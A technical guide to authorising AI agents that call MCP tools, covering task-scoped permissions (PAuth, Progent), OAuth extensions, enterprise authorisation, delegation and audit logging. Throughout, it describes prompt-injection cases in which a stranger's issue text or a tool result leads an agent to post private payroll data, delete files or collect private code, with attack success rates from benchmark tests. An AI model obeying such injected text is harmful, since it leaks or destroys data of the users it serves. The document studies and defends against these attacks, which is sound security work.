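    "arguments": {
      "repository": "billing-app",
      "issue": 57,
      "body": "Salary review: ..."
    }
  }
]
```

Both calls pass all seven of the server's checks, because the developer may comment on any issue in her repositories and her token gives the assistant the same right. If each of the 40 repositories has 100 issues, the token lets the assistant post any text on 4,000 issues, although she only wanted it to post one fixed sentence on two of them.

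Surapani and colleagues argue that a server should consider both what authority the agent holds and whether the content that prompted a call may trigger the use of that authority. A token establishes only what authority the agent holds. Task-scoped authorisation indirectly limits what the prompting content can trigger, by permitting only the operations and arguments that the user's request implies.

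### How PAuth checks a call

*Beyond OAuth* distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer money", from an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". A scope normally covers the operator, even though the user asks only for a specific operation. The paper proposes PAuth, a system that treats the user's request itself as the permission.

In its main example, a user asks an agent to check their Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from their Chase account.

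1. The user reviews the request and signs it, so the agent can't alter the text. Both banks receive the signed request and a description of all the tools involved.
2. Each bank's own language model translates the request into a short program. A strict grammar allows little more than tool calls, arithmetic and conditions. If the model can't produce a valid program in three attempts, the bank authorises no calls for the task.
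3. Ordinary software works out from the program which calls the bank should expect. The bank never runs the program itself. For Chase, the result is this specification, which PAuth calls a natural-language slice:

```text
let balance = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", balance / 4)
```

4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 in an envelope, which contains the value, the expression that produced it and Citi's signature.
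5. The agent calls Chase and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and calculates that the payment should be 300.

| Call to Chase | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay 300 to Citi | Chase makes the payment |
| Pay 301 to Citi | Chase asks the user |
| Pay 300 to John | Chase asks the user |

No language model takes part in the final check, so even an agent completely under an attacker's control cannot change the amount unnoticed. However, an envelope proves only where a value came from. If a request refers to the contact address on an issue, and a stranger filled in that address, the code server will sign it and the check will pass.

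PAuth can't predict values that depend on a model's judgement, so it replaces them with a placeholder that no actual value matches. If the developer had asked the assistant to find and mark the duplicates, the server would have queried every comment. The agent can avoid this by reading the issues first, then giving her a new request to sign, with the issue numbers filled in and highlighted. By then the agent has read the stranger's text, so she has to notice anything extra in the new request.

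### The PAuth test set

AuthBench, the test set for PAuth, has 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping, most of them from AgentDojo. The original wording of 29 tasks left out a value or pointed to a file or web page that contained it, so the researchers added the missing details. For example, they added the new amount to a request to update a rent payment. They also wrote 634 wrong calls, which changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need or skipped a condition.

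| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Wrong calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| With details added | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

PAuth stops a call by asking the user about it, so a wrong call can still go ahead if the user approves it. But these questions should be rarer than ordinary approval prompts. To get the same protection from ordinary prompts, a user would have to check the arguments of every call, and of the 100 tasks, 44 need at least three calls and 26 need at least five.

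The perfect score against wrong calls is unsurprising, because an exact comparison is bound to catch a different amount or recipient once the server has the right rule. The translation in step 2 is harder. Two authors inspected the results by hand and judged that GPT-4.1 got all 100 of the detailed tasks right. Three other models made no errors on the subsets they were given. However, these tasks were clear and self-contained, and real requests often aren't.

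### Are OAuth scopes inadequate for agents?

*Beyond OAuth* calls OAuth's scopes "fundamentally inadequate" for agents. Narrower scopes, such as one for transfers up to $500, would multiply with every tool argument, and none could express "a quarter of my balance" before anyone knows the balance.

This is a fair criticism of ordinary scopes, but OAuth has another way to describe permissions. As *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes, an extension called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) carries structured details. The assistant could ask for this (the type and fields are invented, since each service defines its own):

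```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "issue_comment",
      "repository": "billing-app",
      "issues": [31, 44],
      "body": "Duplicate of #12"
    }
  ]
}
```

A code server that enforced these details would refuse the comment on issue 57. *Beyond OAuth* acknowledges the extension but objects that each call would need its own approval. That isn't quite right, because the field is a list, so one consent page could cover several calls. Its stronger objection is that the user has to approve concrete values, so the extension can't handle a payment that depends on a balance the agent hasn't read yet.

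OAuth can therefore limit an agent to one task when someone can state the arguments in advance. PAuth's main advantage is with values that emerge during the task, especially when they come from another company's server. AuthBench doesn't compare the two approaches, so it doesn't measure how often that advantage matters.

### Progent's policies over tools and arguments

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, requires no changes to the servers. The program sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. Rules that forbid take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it then returns an error message prompting the agent to continue the task another way.

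A policy for the two duplicates could look like this:

```text
allow list_issues when { repository == "billing-app" }
allow read_issue  when { repository == "billing-app" }
allow add_comment when { repository == "billing-app",
                         issue in [31, 44],
                         body == "Duplicate of #12" }
```

| Call | Token's scopes | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Post "Duplicate of #12" on issue 31 | Allowed | Allowed |
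| Read an issue in `payroll` | Allowed | Refused |
| Post the payroll text on issue 57 | Allowed | Refused |
| Post "Duplicate of #12" on issue 31 again | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row shows that such rules describe which calls are acceptable but not how many times the agent may make them. This omission matters for a payment, though hardly for a comment.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model may need to revise the policy later. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The agent learns only after reading the email that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary to Slack. An attacker's instruction would also arrive as text in an email.

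Progent separates changes that reduce the agent's authority from those that extend it. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy automatically only if it allows nothing that the old one refused:

```text
A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)
```

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, makes this comparison. If the stranger's text led the policy-writing model to add issue 57 to the permitted list, the solver would find a comment that only the new policy allows, and the change would need approval, but removing issue 44 would take effect immediately.

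Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of prompt injection tests, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer:

| Test | Arrangement | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Updates, with every extension approved | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Careful review of the first policy and every extension | 0% |
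| ASB | No defence | 70.3% |
| ASB | Updates, with every extension approved | 3.9% |

The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy. The simulated user approved every extension, so the 1.0 and 3.9 per cent figures don't depend on the solver blocking anything. They suggest that the attacks seldom succeeded against the policy-writing model. When the researchers attacked the policy updates directly, attack success rates rose only slightly.

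The 0 per cent figure depends on a reviewer who never allows unrestricted use of sensitive tools and rejects malicious addresses. The experiments on approval prompts showed that real users are less reliable, but they would have few decisions to make, because only 6 per cent of updates extended the agent's authority.

The AgentDojo results exclude two attacks that steered the agent towards a different hotel, because Progent can't stop attacks that use only permitted calls. The agent could also use non-sensitive read-only tools in every task. If an operator put `read_issue` in that group, the agent could read the private issue in `payroll`. A rule that allowed any comment in `billing-app` would then let it publish the issue's text there.

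### Separating a fooled model from actual harm

Progent's success rates combine the model's choice with the defence's response. An attack can fail because the model ignored it or because something blocked the call, and a new run may also produce a different call by chance. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates these by recording the model's choice once and submitting exactly the same call under different authorisation arrangements. The method, called paired replay, works as follows:

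1. The model receives a task, such as summarising `report.txt`, and makes a call to fetch the file.
2. The result includes an injected instruction, for example to delete the file.
3. The test program records the model's next call.
4. It sends this call to the service under each arrangement, resetting the service every time so that one deletion can't affect the next result.

The model is compromised if it chooses a call outside the task's permissions. Harm occurs only if the service also carries out that call.

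Hagverdiyev tested five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Each model ran each scenario ten times. One arrangement used a broad bearer token. The other three limited the agent to the task's actions and resources, one with a scoped token alone, one with DPoP added and one with an external policy program.

| Event after the model read the injection | Number | Share of valid decisions |
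|---|---|---|
| Valid decisions | 6,374 | 100% |
| Model chose a call outside the task's permissions | 2,054 | 32% |
| Service carried it out with the broad token | 1,649 | 26% |
| Service carried it out under any of the three limited arrangements | 0 | 0% |

The calls were identical under every arrangement, so the models were equally compromised in each. Another 405 out-of-scope calls failed even with the broad token. If only the limited arrangements had been tested, the scopes could have appeared to stop those calls. DPoP and the external policy program prevented no more harm than the scoped token, which was expected because the test involved no stolen credentials.

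Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a zero was predictable, because a researcher had supplied the correct permissions and the service only had to compare each call with them. The result doesn't show that anyone can derive such permissions from ordinary requests. The services refused none of the 2,463 permitted calls the models made after reading the injections, so the limits didn't block legitimate calls. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model, but the experiment didn't check whether they finished the task correctly.

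A smaller test with six AgentDojo tasks gave a similar result, with 11 successful attacks in 24 runs under a broad policy and none in 24 under a limited one. This test adds little evidence, because in some of those runs the model never reached the injection, and it completed the user's task in only 5 runs under the broad policy and 6 under the limited one.

These results weaken the case against OAuth scopes. A well-chosen scope stopped every attack that needed a different action or resource. But limiting actions and resources can't stop an attack that passes harmful arguments to a permitted action on a permitted resource. A scope that permits commenting on `billing-app` would allow the comment containing payroll data. In an early trial, Hagverdiyev also saw an agent make the same legitimate payment twice. PAuth and Progent check arguments, but neither, as described, counts how often the agent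 makes a permitted call.

### Making privilege a cost in the agent's plan

PAuth and Progent restrict an agent after it has chosen a call. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which the agent considers how much authority each option needs while it is still planning. The agent's owner sets a small baseline of permanent authority and a wider envelope from which the agent can request more. The organisation sets a ceiling that rules out certain combinations of authority, most importantly the lethal trifecta.

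Any authority beyond the baseline is a lease, lasting at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in the proposal's example. While the agent holds a lease, it pays from a budget that slowly refills:

```text
cost per minute = s × Σ (h × power)
s = 1 / (1 − share of a forbidden combination already present)
```

Power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. In the worked example, an agent that reads public issues already has one of the three parts, untrusted content, so *s* is 1.5. Reading the code of a public repository uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Writing to that repository adds a way to send data out, which raises *s* to 3, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. The issuer of credentials refuses to grant the third part, regardless of the number of units.

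The agent sees these costs before it acts. If asked to fix a failing build, it could read the code for six minutes, request write access for the next six and then give up both read and write access. That would cost 93 units, while holding both for 20 minutes would cost 240.

In a second example, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before it reaches its limit. The owner, who expected only an issue summary, then gets a single request for access to 22 more. That request is easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts would be.

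The ceiling blocks publication in this example. The budget only limits how many repositories the agent can read and for how long, and copying a file takes seconds. All these figures come from a simulation with parameters the researchers chose, not from tests with a real agent.

It is also uncertain whether models would respond to the costs. In the earlier tests of labels on tools, showing Qwen3.5-397B a privilege cost for each tool barely reduced its use of higher-privilege ones, but those costs did not count against a budget. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing visible costs with and without an enforced budget, which would show whether the costs themselves influence the agent. Their ceiling and budget would still apply if the agent ignored the costs.

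### Objections to task-scoped limits

A precise limit needs a precise request, but people often make vague ones. *Beyond OAuth* treats ambiguity as a separate problem, because even a clear request gets an overly broad scope under OAuth. It suggests that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm. This is reasonable, but PAuth depends on the wording much more than scopes do. If the developer asks the assistant to "clean up the duplicates", the server's model might interpret this as commenting on them, closing them or deleting them, and then enforce its guess exactly. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests agents on this kind of gap between what users say and what they mean. Its simulated user has a stated intention and a list of actions they don't authorise, but replies only when the agent contacts them, so an agent that never asks may go beyond what the user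 meant.

An attacker might also manipulate the text from which a model writes the policy, so that the agent gets a broad grant and every later check passes. Progent and PAuth reduce this danger by deriving the first limits from the user's request, before any outside content arrives, but this doesn't help if the user pastes a stranger's email into the request. In PAuth, each server's model also reads the tool descriptions from the other connected servers, and a malicious server could hide instructions in its own descriptions. The grammar would reject malformed output, but not a well-formed program that pays the wrong person. Giving the model only tool descriptions that the operator has approved would close this route.

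Later updates carry a similar risk. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could lead Progent to relax its own limits. The paper describes a version without the solver check. That check now sends any update that would relax the limits for approval, so the protection depends on whoever approves it.

The policy-writing model can also make ordinary mistakes. *Beyond OAuth* argues that most would only cause extra questions, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. This is convincing for random errors but less so for misunderstandings. If the agent and the server both misread "last month's invoice" in the same way, the wrong payment will match the wrong rule. A missing condition, such as a spending limit, could also allow a purchase the user didn't want. For payments, the user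 should see the resulting rule as well as the request.

Even correct limits can block legitimate work. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* notes that task-scoped methods govern actions on existing resources, but an authorised call may return a new one. If the assistant creates a repository, the original policy can't have named it, so someone has to decide what the assistant may do there. Under elastic least privilege, an agent that has read both private code and public issues can't write to a public repository for the rest of the session, even if the user wants to publish that code. Parkinson and colleagues would let the owner make an exception for a single use. Each system then relies on a human decision, which is acceptable only if such cases are rare.

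PAuth also requires a lot of each server, which must run a language model, sign its results and read the user's whole request, including the parts meant for other companies. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task in the tests, depending on the model, and the operator of every server involved has to pay it. Each operator can add the software to its MCP server independently and without changing the tools, but if Citi didn't take part, Chase would have no signed balance to check.

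*Beyond OAuth* offers a compromise in which an organisation runs a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth tokens and does the checking, so the service behind it needs no changes. Progent can also run as a proxy, but it can't control the agent's built-in tools that bypass the proxy. If the agent holds the token, someone who steals it can also avoid the policy by calling the server directly. The most practical arrangement for the developer's employer is therefore to run a policy check like Progent's in the gateway that already holds the code host's credential. If the gateway ties each policy to the agent's token, someone who steals that token can make only the calls the current task allows.

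## Authorising agents when no user is asked

The developer's team wants a summary of the open issues in `billing-app` every morning, so a job runs at 1 a.m. to produce it. Nobody is at a browser then to sign in or approve anything. Users also see no consent page when an employer has approved a connection in advance, or when one agent passes work to another. In all three cases, an administrator decides what the agent may do, either directly or by writing rules.

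### A job with its own identity

In OAuth's client credentials flow, a program obtains a token for itself rather than for a user. The original authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) mentioned this flow, but later revisions dropped it. According to a proposal to restore it, this left MCP with no method for authorising programs that have no user. The flow is now an optional extension.

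An administrator first registers the job with the authorisation server. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* describes two ways for the job to prove its identity afterwards. It can send a client secret, which works like a password, so anyone who copies the secret can obtain tokens until someone replaces it. The recommended way is a signed assertion, a short JWT that the job signs with its private key:

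```json
{
  "iss": "nightly-summary",
  "sub": "nightly-summary",
  "aud": "https://sign-in.example",
  "iat": 1790038800,
  "exp": 1790039100
}
```

Both `iss` and `sub` contain the job's client ID. The only permitted `aud` value is the authorisation server's issuer identifier, so a server that received the assertion could not use it at a different one. This assertion expires after five minutes. The job sends it with the request for a token:

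```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: sign-in.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=client_credentials
&client_assertion_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Aclient-assertion-type%3Ajwt-bearer
&client_assertion=eyJhbGciOi...
&scope=issues%3Aread
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fcode-server.example%2Fmcp
```

The private key never crosses the network, but it lasts as long as a secret would, and anyone who copied it could sign new assertions, so it belongs where the agent can't read it. If the job and the MCP server run in the same cloud, the cloud platform may be able to confirm the job's identity, which leaves no stored secret to steal, as Zuplo's *Machine-to-machine (M2M) MCP authentication with the client credentials grant* notes.

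A malicious MCP server could name its own authorisation server to collect the job's secret. The sample code in the official documentation therefore sets the expected issuer in advance, and the client sends the credentials only to that issuer.

The token that comes back might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://sign-in.example",
  "aud": "https://code-server.example/mcp",
  "sub": "nightly-summary",
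  "client_id": "nightly-summary",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "exp": 1790039700
}
```

The code server checks the signature, audience, expiry and scope as it would for the developer's token, but `sub` identifies a service instead of a person. The authorisation server must keep the two kinds of identifier distinct. Otherwise, someone could register a job called `user-4821` and the code server might treat it as the developer.

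### Who sets the job's limits

A delegated token limits an agent to what the developer approved and, if the server checks her permissions, to what those allow. The nightly job has neither limit. The authorisation server grants it whatever scopes its registration allows, and the code server can't use a person's access at the code host to decide which repositories the job may read. An administrator has to set both limits before the first run. For the summary, these are the `issues:read` scope and the `billing-app` repository.

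If text in a stranger's issue then leads the job's model to call `add_comment`, the server refuses because the token lacks the required scope. The Model Context Protocol lets a client acting on its own behalf either attempt step-up authorisation or abort immediately. If the registration also allowed `issues:write`, the job could fetch a wider token and post the comment within seconds, without anyone being asked. Aborting is the better default because a job that does the same work every night should not need new permissions. A request for them means either somebody has changed the job or something has gone wrong, and an administrator should investigate in both cases.

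The host needs a fixed list of tools for a similar reason. In Zuplo's sample for the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, any tool missing from the list triggers a permission prompt, and an unattended run never gets past it. Listing every tool would avoid this but also remove a useful limit on what the agent can call.

Giving the job its own identity can create a new confused deputy. If the job posts its summary of `billing-app` issues in a company-wide channel, colleagues with no access to `billing-app` can read it. Zuplo advises against client credentials when an agent calls on behalf of a named person and the API enforces that person's permissions. If the developer wants her own task done overnight, she can sign in beforehand and let the host renew her token, so that the calls still run under her authority.

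Zuplo still described the extension as a draft on 29 July 2026. The official page now links to a specification in a directory that, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, holds stable extensions. Their published revisions can't change. In July, Model Context Protocol's community-maintained *Extension Support Matrix* showed no client with the extension, and Zuplo reports that the documentation for both ChatGPT and Claude rules out machine-to-machine grants. MCP's TypeScript and Python SDKs do support it, so for now it mainly suits agents that a company writes itself. Such an agent can also request the token with its own code and put it in the `Authorization` header, and the server will see an ordinary bearer token.

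### When the employer has decided in advance

At work, the developer may be the wrong person to ask for consent, because her employer owns the code. When each employee clicks through dozens of consent pages, the security team has no consistent policy and no record of what people have granted. Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), a Model Context Protocol extension declared stable in June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees already use to sign in to work applications.

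The extension depends on existing relationships. The assistant and the code server's authorisation server must both already accept sign-ins from that identity provider. The draft standard behind EMA also advises limiting it to clients that can keep a credential of their own, so the developer's desktop assistant would not qualify, but a version that runs on its maker's servers could. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* sets out the exchange:

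1. The developer signs in to the assistant with her company account, and the assistant receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant sends the ID token to the identity provider and asks for permission to reach the code server.
3. The identity provider applies the administrator's policy, which may depend on her group, her role or the conditions of her sign-in. If the policy allows the connection, it issues an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG.
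4. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the code server's authorisation server, which checks it and returns an access token for the code server.
5. The assistant calls the code server with that token. For the calendar server it repeats steps 2 to 4 and gets a separate token.

The developer's browser takes part only in step 1. The ID-JAG for the code server might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://id.employer.example",
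  "sub": "E-20719",
  "email": "developer@employer.example",
  "aud": "https://sign-in.example",
  "resource": "https://code-server.example/mcp",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/hosted.json",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "jti": "9b27c4e1",
  "iat": 1790064000,
  "exp": 1790064300
}
```

`aud` names the authorisation server that may accept the grant, and `resource` names the MCP server the assistant wants to reach. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) says the most common early mistake is confusing the two. `scope` lists the access the identity provider granted, which can be less than the assistant requested. In the specification's example, engineers get read-only access to source control from a code editor, while the marketing department can read and write internal documents.

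The authorisation server must verify that it is the sole audience and that `client_id` matches the client making the request. Anthropic also tells operators to keep a list of trusted issuers for each customer and to reject any other issuer, even if the signature is valid. Without that list, one customer's identity provider could assert the identities of another customer's employees.

Matching `E-20719` to an account at the code host is harder. Model Context Protocol recommends relying on `sub` and using the email address only to find accounts that existed before EMA. If the code host matched people by email alone, a new employee who inherited a former employee's address would also get their account. WorkOS expects account-takeover bugs here because the specification doesn't define what to do when an email matches an account with a different `sub`.

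### How quickly central withdrawal works

If the developer changes teams, an administrator can remove her access to the code server in one place. Model Context Protocol describes the effect as immediate across all clients. That is true of new grants, but an access token already issued keeps working until it expires, unless the server has some way to learn of the change. The assistant may also reuse an ID-JAG to get further access tokens until the grant itself expires. The longest delay is therefore:

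```text
lifetime of the ID-JAG + lifetime of the access token
5 minutes + 60 minutes = 65 minutes
```

The five-minute figure comes from the sample response in WorkOS's article, and the one-hour figure from Anthropic's example of a short token lifetime. The draft sets no maximum lifetime for an ID-JAG, so a company that wants to withdraw access quickly has to configure that lifetime at its identity provider and the access token's lifetime at each authorisation server.

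Short lifetimes don't cause extra sign-ins, because Claude keeps a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider and uses it to request new assertions in the background. This refresh token needs more protection than any access token, because it can be used to gain access to every server the employer has approved.

### What the employee no longer decides

| Decision | With consent pages | With EMA |
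|---|---|---|
| Which client may reach which server | The employee | An administrator |
| Which scopes the client may have | The employee approves or refuses a request | The administrator's policy for her group or role |
| Which account the client uses | The employee, who may pick a personal one | The company account |
| When all access ends | Someone withdraws it server by server | An administrator withdraws it centrally |
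| Whether a particular call runs | The host may ask her | The host may ask her |

This tradeoff is worthwhile for company data, because the employer bears the loss if a connection is too broad, and tired employees are poor judges of consent pages. But a consent page also gave the developer a chance to notice a strange client or an excessive scope. With EMA, a policy mistake affects everyone in the group at once, and none of them sees a page that might reveal it.

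The connection can also happen in the middle of a conversation. When a tool call fails for lack of a token, Claude normally shows a card inviting the user to connect. Under EMA, according to Anthropic, it obtains the token silently and repeats the call. An injected instruction could therefore connect the agent to a server the developer has never used. If the policy approves a payroll database and a web reader separately, her agent may end up with the lethal trifecta, although no administrator considered the two together. The policy should assess combinations of servers, and the host should show employees which servers are connected and let them switch servers off.

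The identity provider also receives no information about how a grant is used, so its records show that the assistant could reach the code server, but not which tools it called.

Okta was the first identity provider to support EMA, and the June announcement listed Claude, VS Code and seven server operators, including Asana and Figma. Although the extension is labelled stable, not every product that uses it is. Anthropic describes its implementation in its documentation as a beta with a waiting list, and Atlassian described its own as a private beta. The ID-JAG format was also still a draft in May 2026, the date of the latest revision that WorkOS described.

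### Passing work to another agent

Suppose the developer's assistant has `issues:read` and `issues:write` and hands the search for duplicates to a triage agent. Giving that agent the assistant's token is the quickest method, but it would let the triage agent post comments as well as read issues, and the code server would log the triage agent's calls as the assistant's.

In a safer chain, each agent can pass on only authority it already has, and usually less:

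```text
authority(triage agent) ⊆ authority(assistant) ⊆ authority(developer)
```

The assistant can use token exchange to request a narrower token from the authorisation server. In the new token, `sub` still names the developer, but `act` names the triage agent and `scope` contains only `issues:read`. The code server can then allow a call only if the developer and the triage agent are both permitted to make it and the scope covers it. If the token named only one of them, the server could check only that one's permissions.

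Token exchange doesn't guarantee that the new token is narrower than the original. The authorisation server decides what the new token contains, so its operator has to forbid added scopes and later expiry times.

For limits on quantity, comparing each agent with the one above it isn't enough. If the assistant may spend $20 and passes that limit to three agents, each stays within the assistant's authority, but together they can spend $60. Unlike a scope, which can be copied to each agent, a budget has to be divided among them.

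The triage agent often needs no token, because the assistant can read the issues itself and pass on the text. The triage agent would then have no authority of its own to misuse. An injection in the text could still distort the triage agent's answer, so the assistant should treat that answer as untrusted.

### Resources an agent obtains during its work

An agent can also gain authority that nobody passed to it. It might rent a computer, register an account or create an API key, and each of these can give it access that the original token didn't. *Beyond OAuth* and similar proposals check the call that creates the resource. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* adds a separate check of what the call returns.

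In the paper's main example, a task is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer. The payment, the amount and the permission to place the order are all valid, but the provider returns an administrator credential with access to outside networks. Checks on the purchase can't detect this, because the purchase record could be the same if the result were harmless. Money is also a poor measure of authority. An agent limited to one worker could enrol four free ones under different names, and a refund returns the money but doesn't destroy the credential.

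The proposed system splits the acquisition into six steps:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Propose | The agent asks to acquire a resource for the task |
| Reserve | The system sets aside the money or other allowance |
| Dispatch | It sends the order to the provider |
| Quarantine | It puts the result in a vault, out of the agent's reach |
| Resolve | It reads the provider's records to find out what the resource can really do |
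| Activate | It compares this with the task's limits and, if they permit it, lets the agent use the resource |

Even then the agent receives only a handle, and a broker checks every use of it. The limits apply to everything the task has acquired, so they can allow it to hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing, but never both, even if different agents acquire them. The large cloud providers already have narrower versions of this separation. On AWS, for example, permission to start a machine doesn't include permission to give that machine a particular role.

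In tests, the paper's reference rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further 18 cases that led from MCP calls to starting software containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised start. The researchers had specified these cases in advance, so the results show that the system follows its rules but don't show whether anyone can write adequate rules for real providers. Their audit of five outside sources suggests that writing such rules would be difficult, because none of the 32 units they examined supplied all the information that activation requires.

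The guarantees also depend on every result passing through the broker, because otherwise a tool could return a new key as text and the model would read it. A company can apply the main idea without the full system by having its gateway remove any credential from a tool's result and store it until someone has checked what it gives access to.

### Choosing whose authority the agent uses

For some actions, neither the user's token nor the agent's own should be enough. The agent can instead submit a request, such as one to delete `billing-test`, to a separate service that holds the credential for deletions. The service shows the exact request to someone entitled to approve it and, if they approve, carries out only that request. The agent's token lets it request deletions but not perform them, so an injected instruction can at most produce an unwanted request.

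| Situation | Whose authority to use | Who sets the limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wants work done with her own data | The user's, through a delegated token | She does, on a consent page | She may approve too much |
| An employee uses company systems | The user's, through EMA where the products support it | An administrator, by group or role | A mistake in the policy affects the whole group unseen |
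| A scheduled job serves a team or a system | The agent's own, through client credentials | An administrator, when registering the job | Its output may reach people who lack access to the source |
| One agent passes part of a user's task to another | The user's, with the acting agent named and fewer scopes | The authorisation server, by refusing any increase | Shared budgets may multiply |
| An action is hard to undo, or would activate a new credential | A separate service's, after approval | The service's operator and the approver | The approver may not read the request |

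## Logging calls, revoking access and testing the deployment

Suppose one of these arrangements fails, and a colleague finds text from `payroll` in a public comment on issue 57 of `billing-app`. The developer's employer has to find out which program posted the comment, on whose authority, and what else that program read, and then revoke its access. How much the employer can learn depends on what the host, the MCP server and the code host recorded at the time.

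### What to record for each call

MCP gives basic guidance on logging but leaves the contents of an audit log to whoever builds the server. According to NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance document from the US National Security Agency, many implementations log nothing or only minimal operational data. The code server could store a record like this for every call:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-09-21T14:32:07Z",
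  "trace_id": "4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736",
  "user": "user-4821",
  "client": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "agent": "not stated",
  "token_id": "tok-7f3a",
  "source_address": "203.0.113.24",
  "tool": "add_comment",
  "target": "billing-app/issues/57",
  "arguments_digest": "hmac-sha256:9c41d7...",
  "scope_used": "issues:write",
  "decision": "allowed",
  "approval": "none recorded",
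  "downstream_call": "POST /repos/billing-app/issues/57/comments",
  "result_digest": "hmac-sha256:1be085..."
}
```

The `token_id` identifies the token without containing it. Some fields are more reliable than others:

| Field | Where the server gets it | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| User, client, scope | The verified token | Good, though a malicious local program can borrow a desktop assistant's client ID |
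| Agent | The token's `act` claim, if it has one | Without the claim, only the host knows which agent made the call |
| Tool, target, arguments | The body of the request | Good |
| Decision, downstream call | The server's own actions | Good, unless someone has compromised the server |
| Approval | The host | The server can't verify it |
| Trace identifier | The host | Any client can write any value |

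Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by the chain of parties behind it, its operation, target, arguments, scope and time, and its provenance, which is evidence of the source of the content that prompted the call. The code server can't record provenance because it never receives the conversation, so the host has to log which issues, files and pages the model had read before each call.

The server should record refused calls in the same way. Several refusals in a row may be the first sign that an injected instruction is making the agent try one tool after another. The NSA also wants logs to help detect authorisation failures and repeated or malformed requests.

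### Following one task through several logs

The host, the MCP server and the code host each keep their own log. To connect the entries, the host can give the whole task one trace identifier and send it in the `_meta` block of every call:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
```

The long part in the middle identifies the trace, and the part after it identifies this step. The MCP server passes the trace identifier on when it calls the code host.

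Revision 2026-07-28 documents the names of the three trace fields, `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. The names have to match exactly. The Model Context Protocol proposal warns that if one developer wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` instead of `traceparent`, traces would break and log entries would no longer match up.

The JSON-RPC `id` can't link a call to its retry. If the connection breaks before the response arrives, the client must send the call again under a new `id`, according to the Model Context Protocol list of changes. The log may then show two `add_comment` calls with different `id` values. If they have the same trace identifier and arguments, they are probably one call and its retry, though the model may have made two separate calls.

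The server should also give each call its own identifier, because a dishonest client can invent or reuse a trace identifier. The host should keep names and prompt text out of `baggage`, since its contents can travel to every service that handles the task.

### Two logs of the same incident

Suppose six people and the nightly job share one static key, and the code host logs the incident like this:

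```text
14:31:52  team-key  GET   billing-app/issues/57
14:31:58  team-key  GET   payroll/issues/3
14:32:07  team-key  POST  billing-app/issues/57/comments
```

With delegated tokens, the MCP server's log could contain this (shortened):

```text
14:31:52  user-4821  assistant  4bf9...  read_issue   billing-app/57  issues:read
14:31:58  user-4821  assistant  4bf9...  read_issue   payroll/3       issues:read
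14:32:07  user-4821  assistant  4bf9...  add_comment  billing-app/57  issues:write
```

| Question | Shared static key | Delegated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| What did the program read and publish? | Answered | Answered |
| Whose authority did it use? | One of six people's, or the job's | The developer's |
| Which program made the calls? | Unknown | The assistant, or something using its client ID |
| Do the three calls belong to one task? | Likely, from the times | Yes, if the trace identifier is honest |
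| Did someone steal the credential? | Perhaps visible from the source address | Also visible if the host's log has no matching calls |
| What must the employer switch off? | The key, which stops everyone's work | The developer's grant to this assistant |
| Why did the model make the calls? | Unknown | Unknown |

The shared key causes most of the gaps in the middle column. Giving each person and program a separate static key would fill several of them. Logs can also be poor with delegated tokens, for example if the MCP server uses one shared account at the code host and keeps no records of its own. If an agent finds a key and calls the code host directly, the call won't appear in the MCP server's log.

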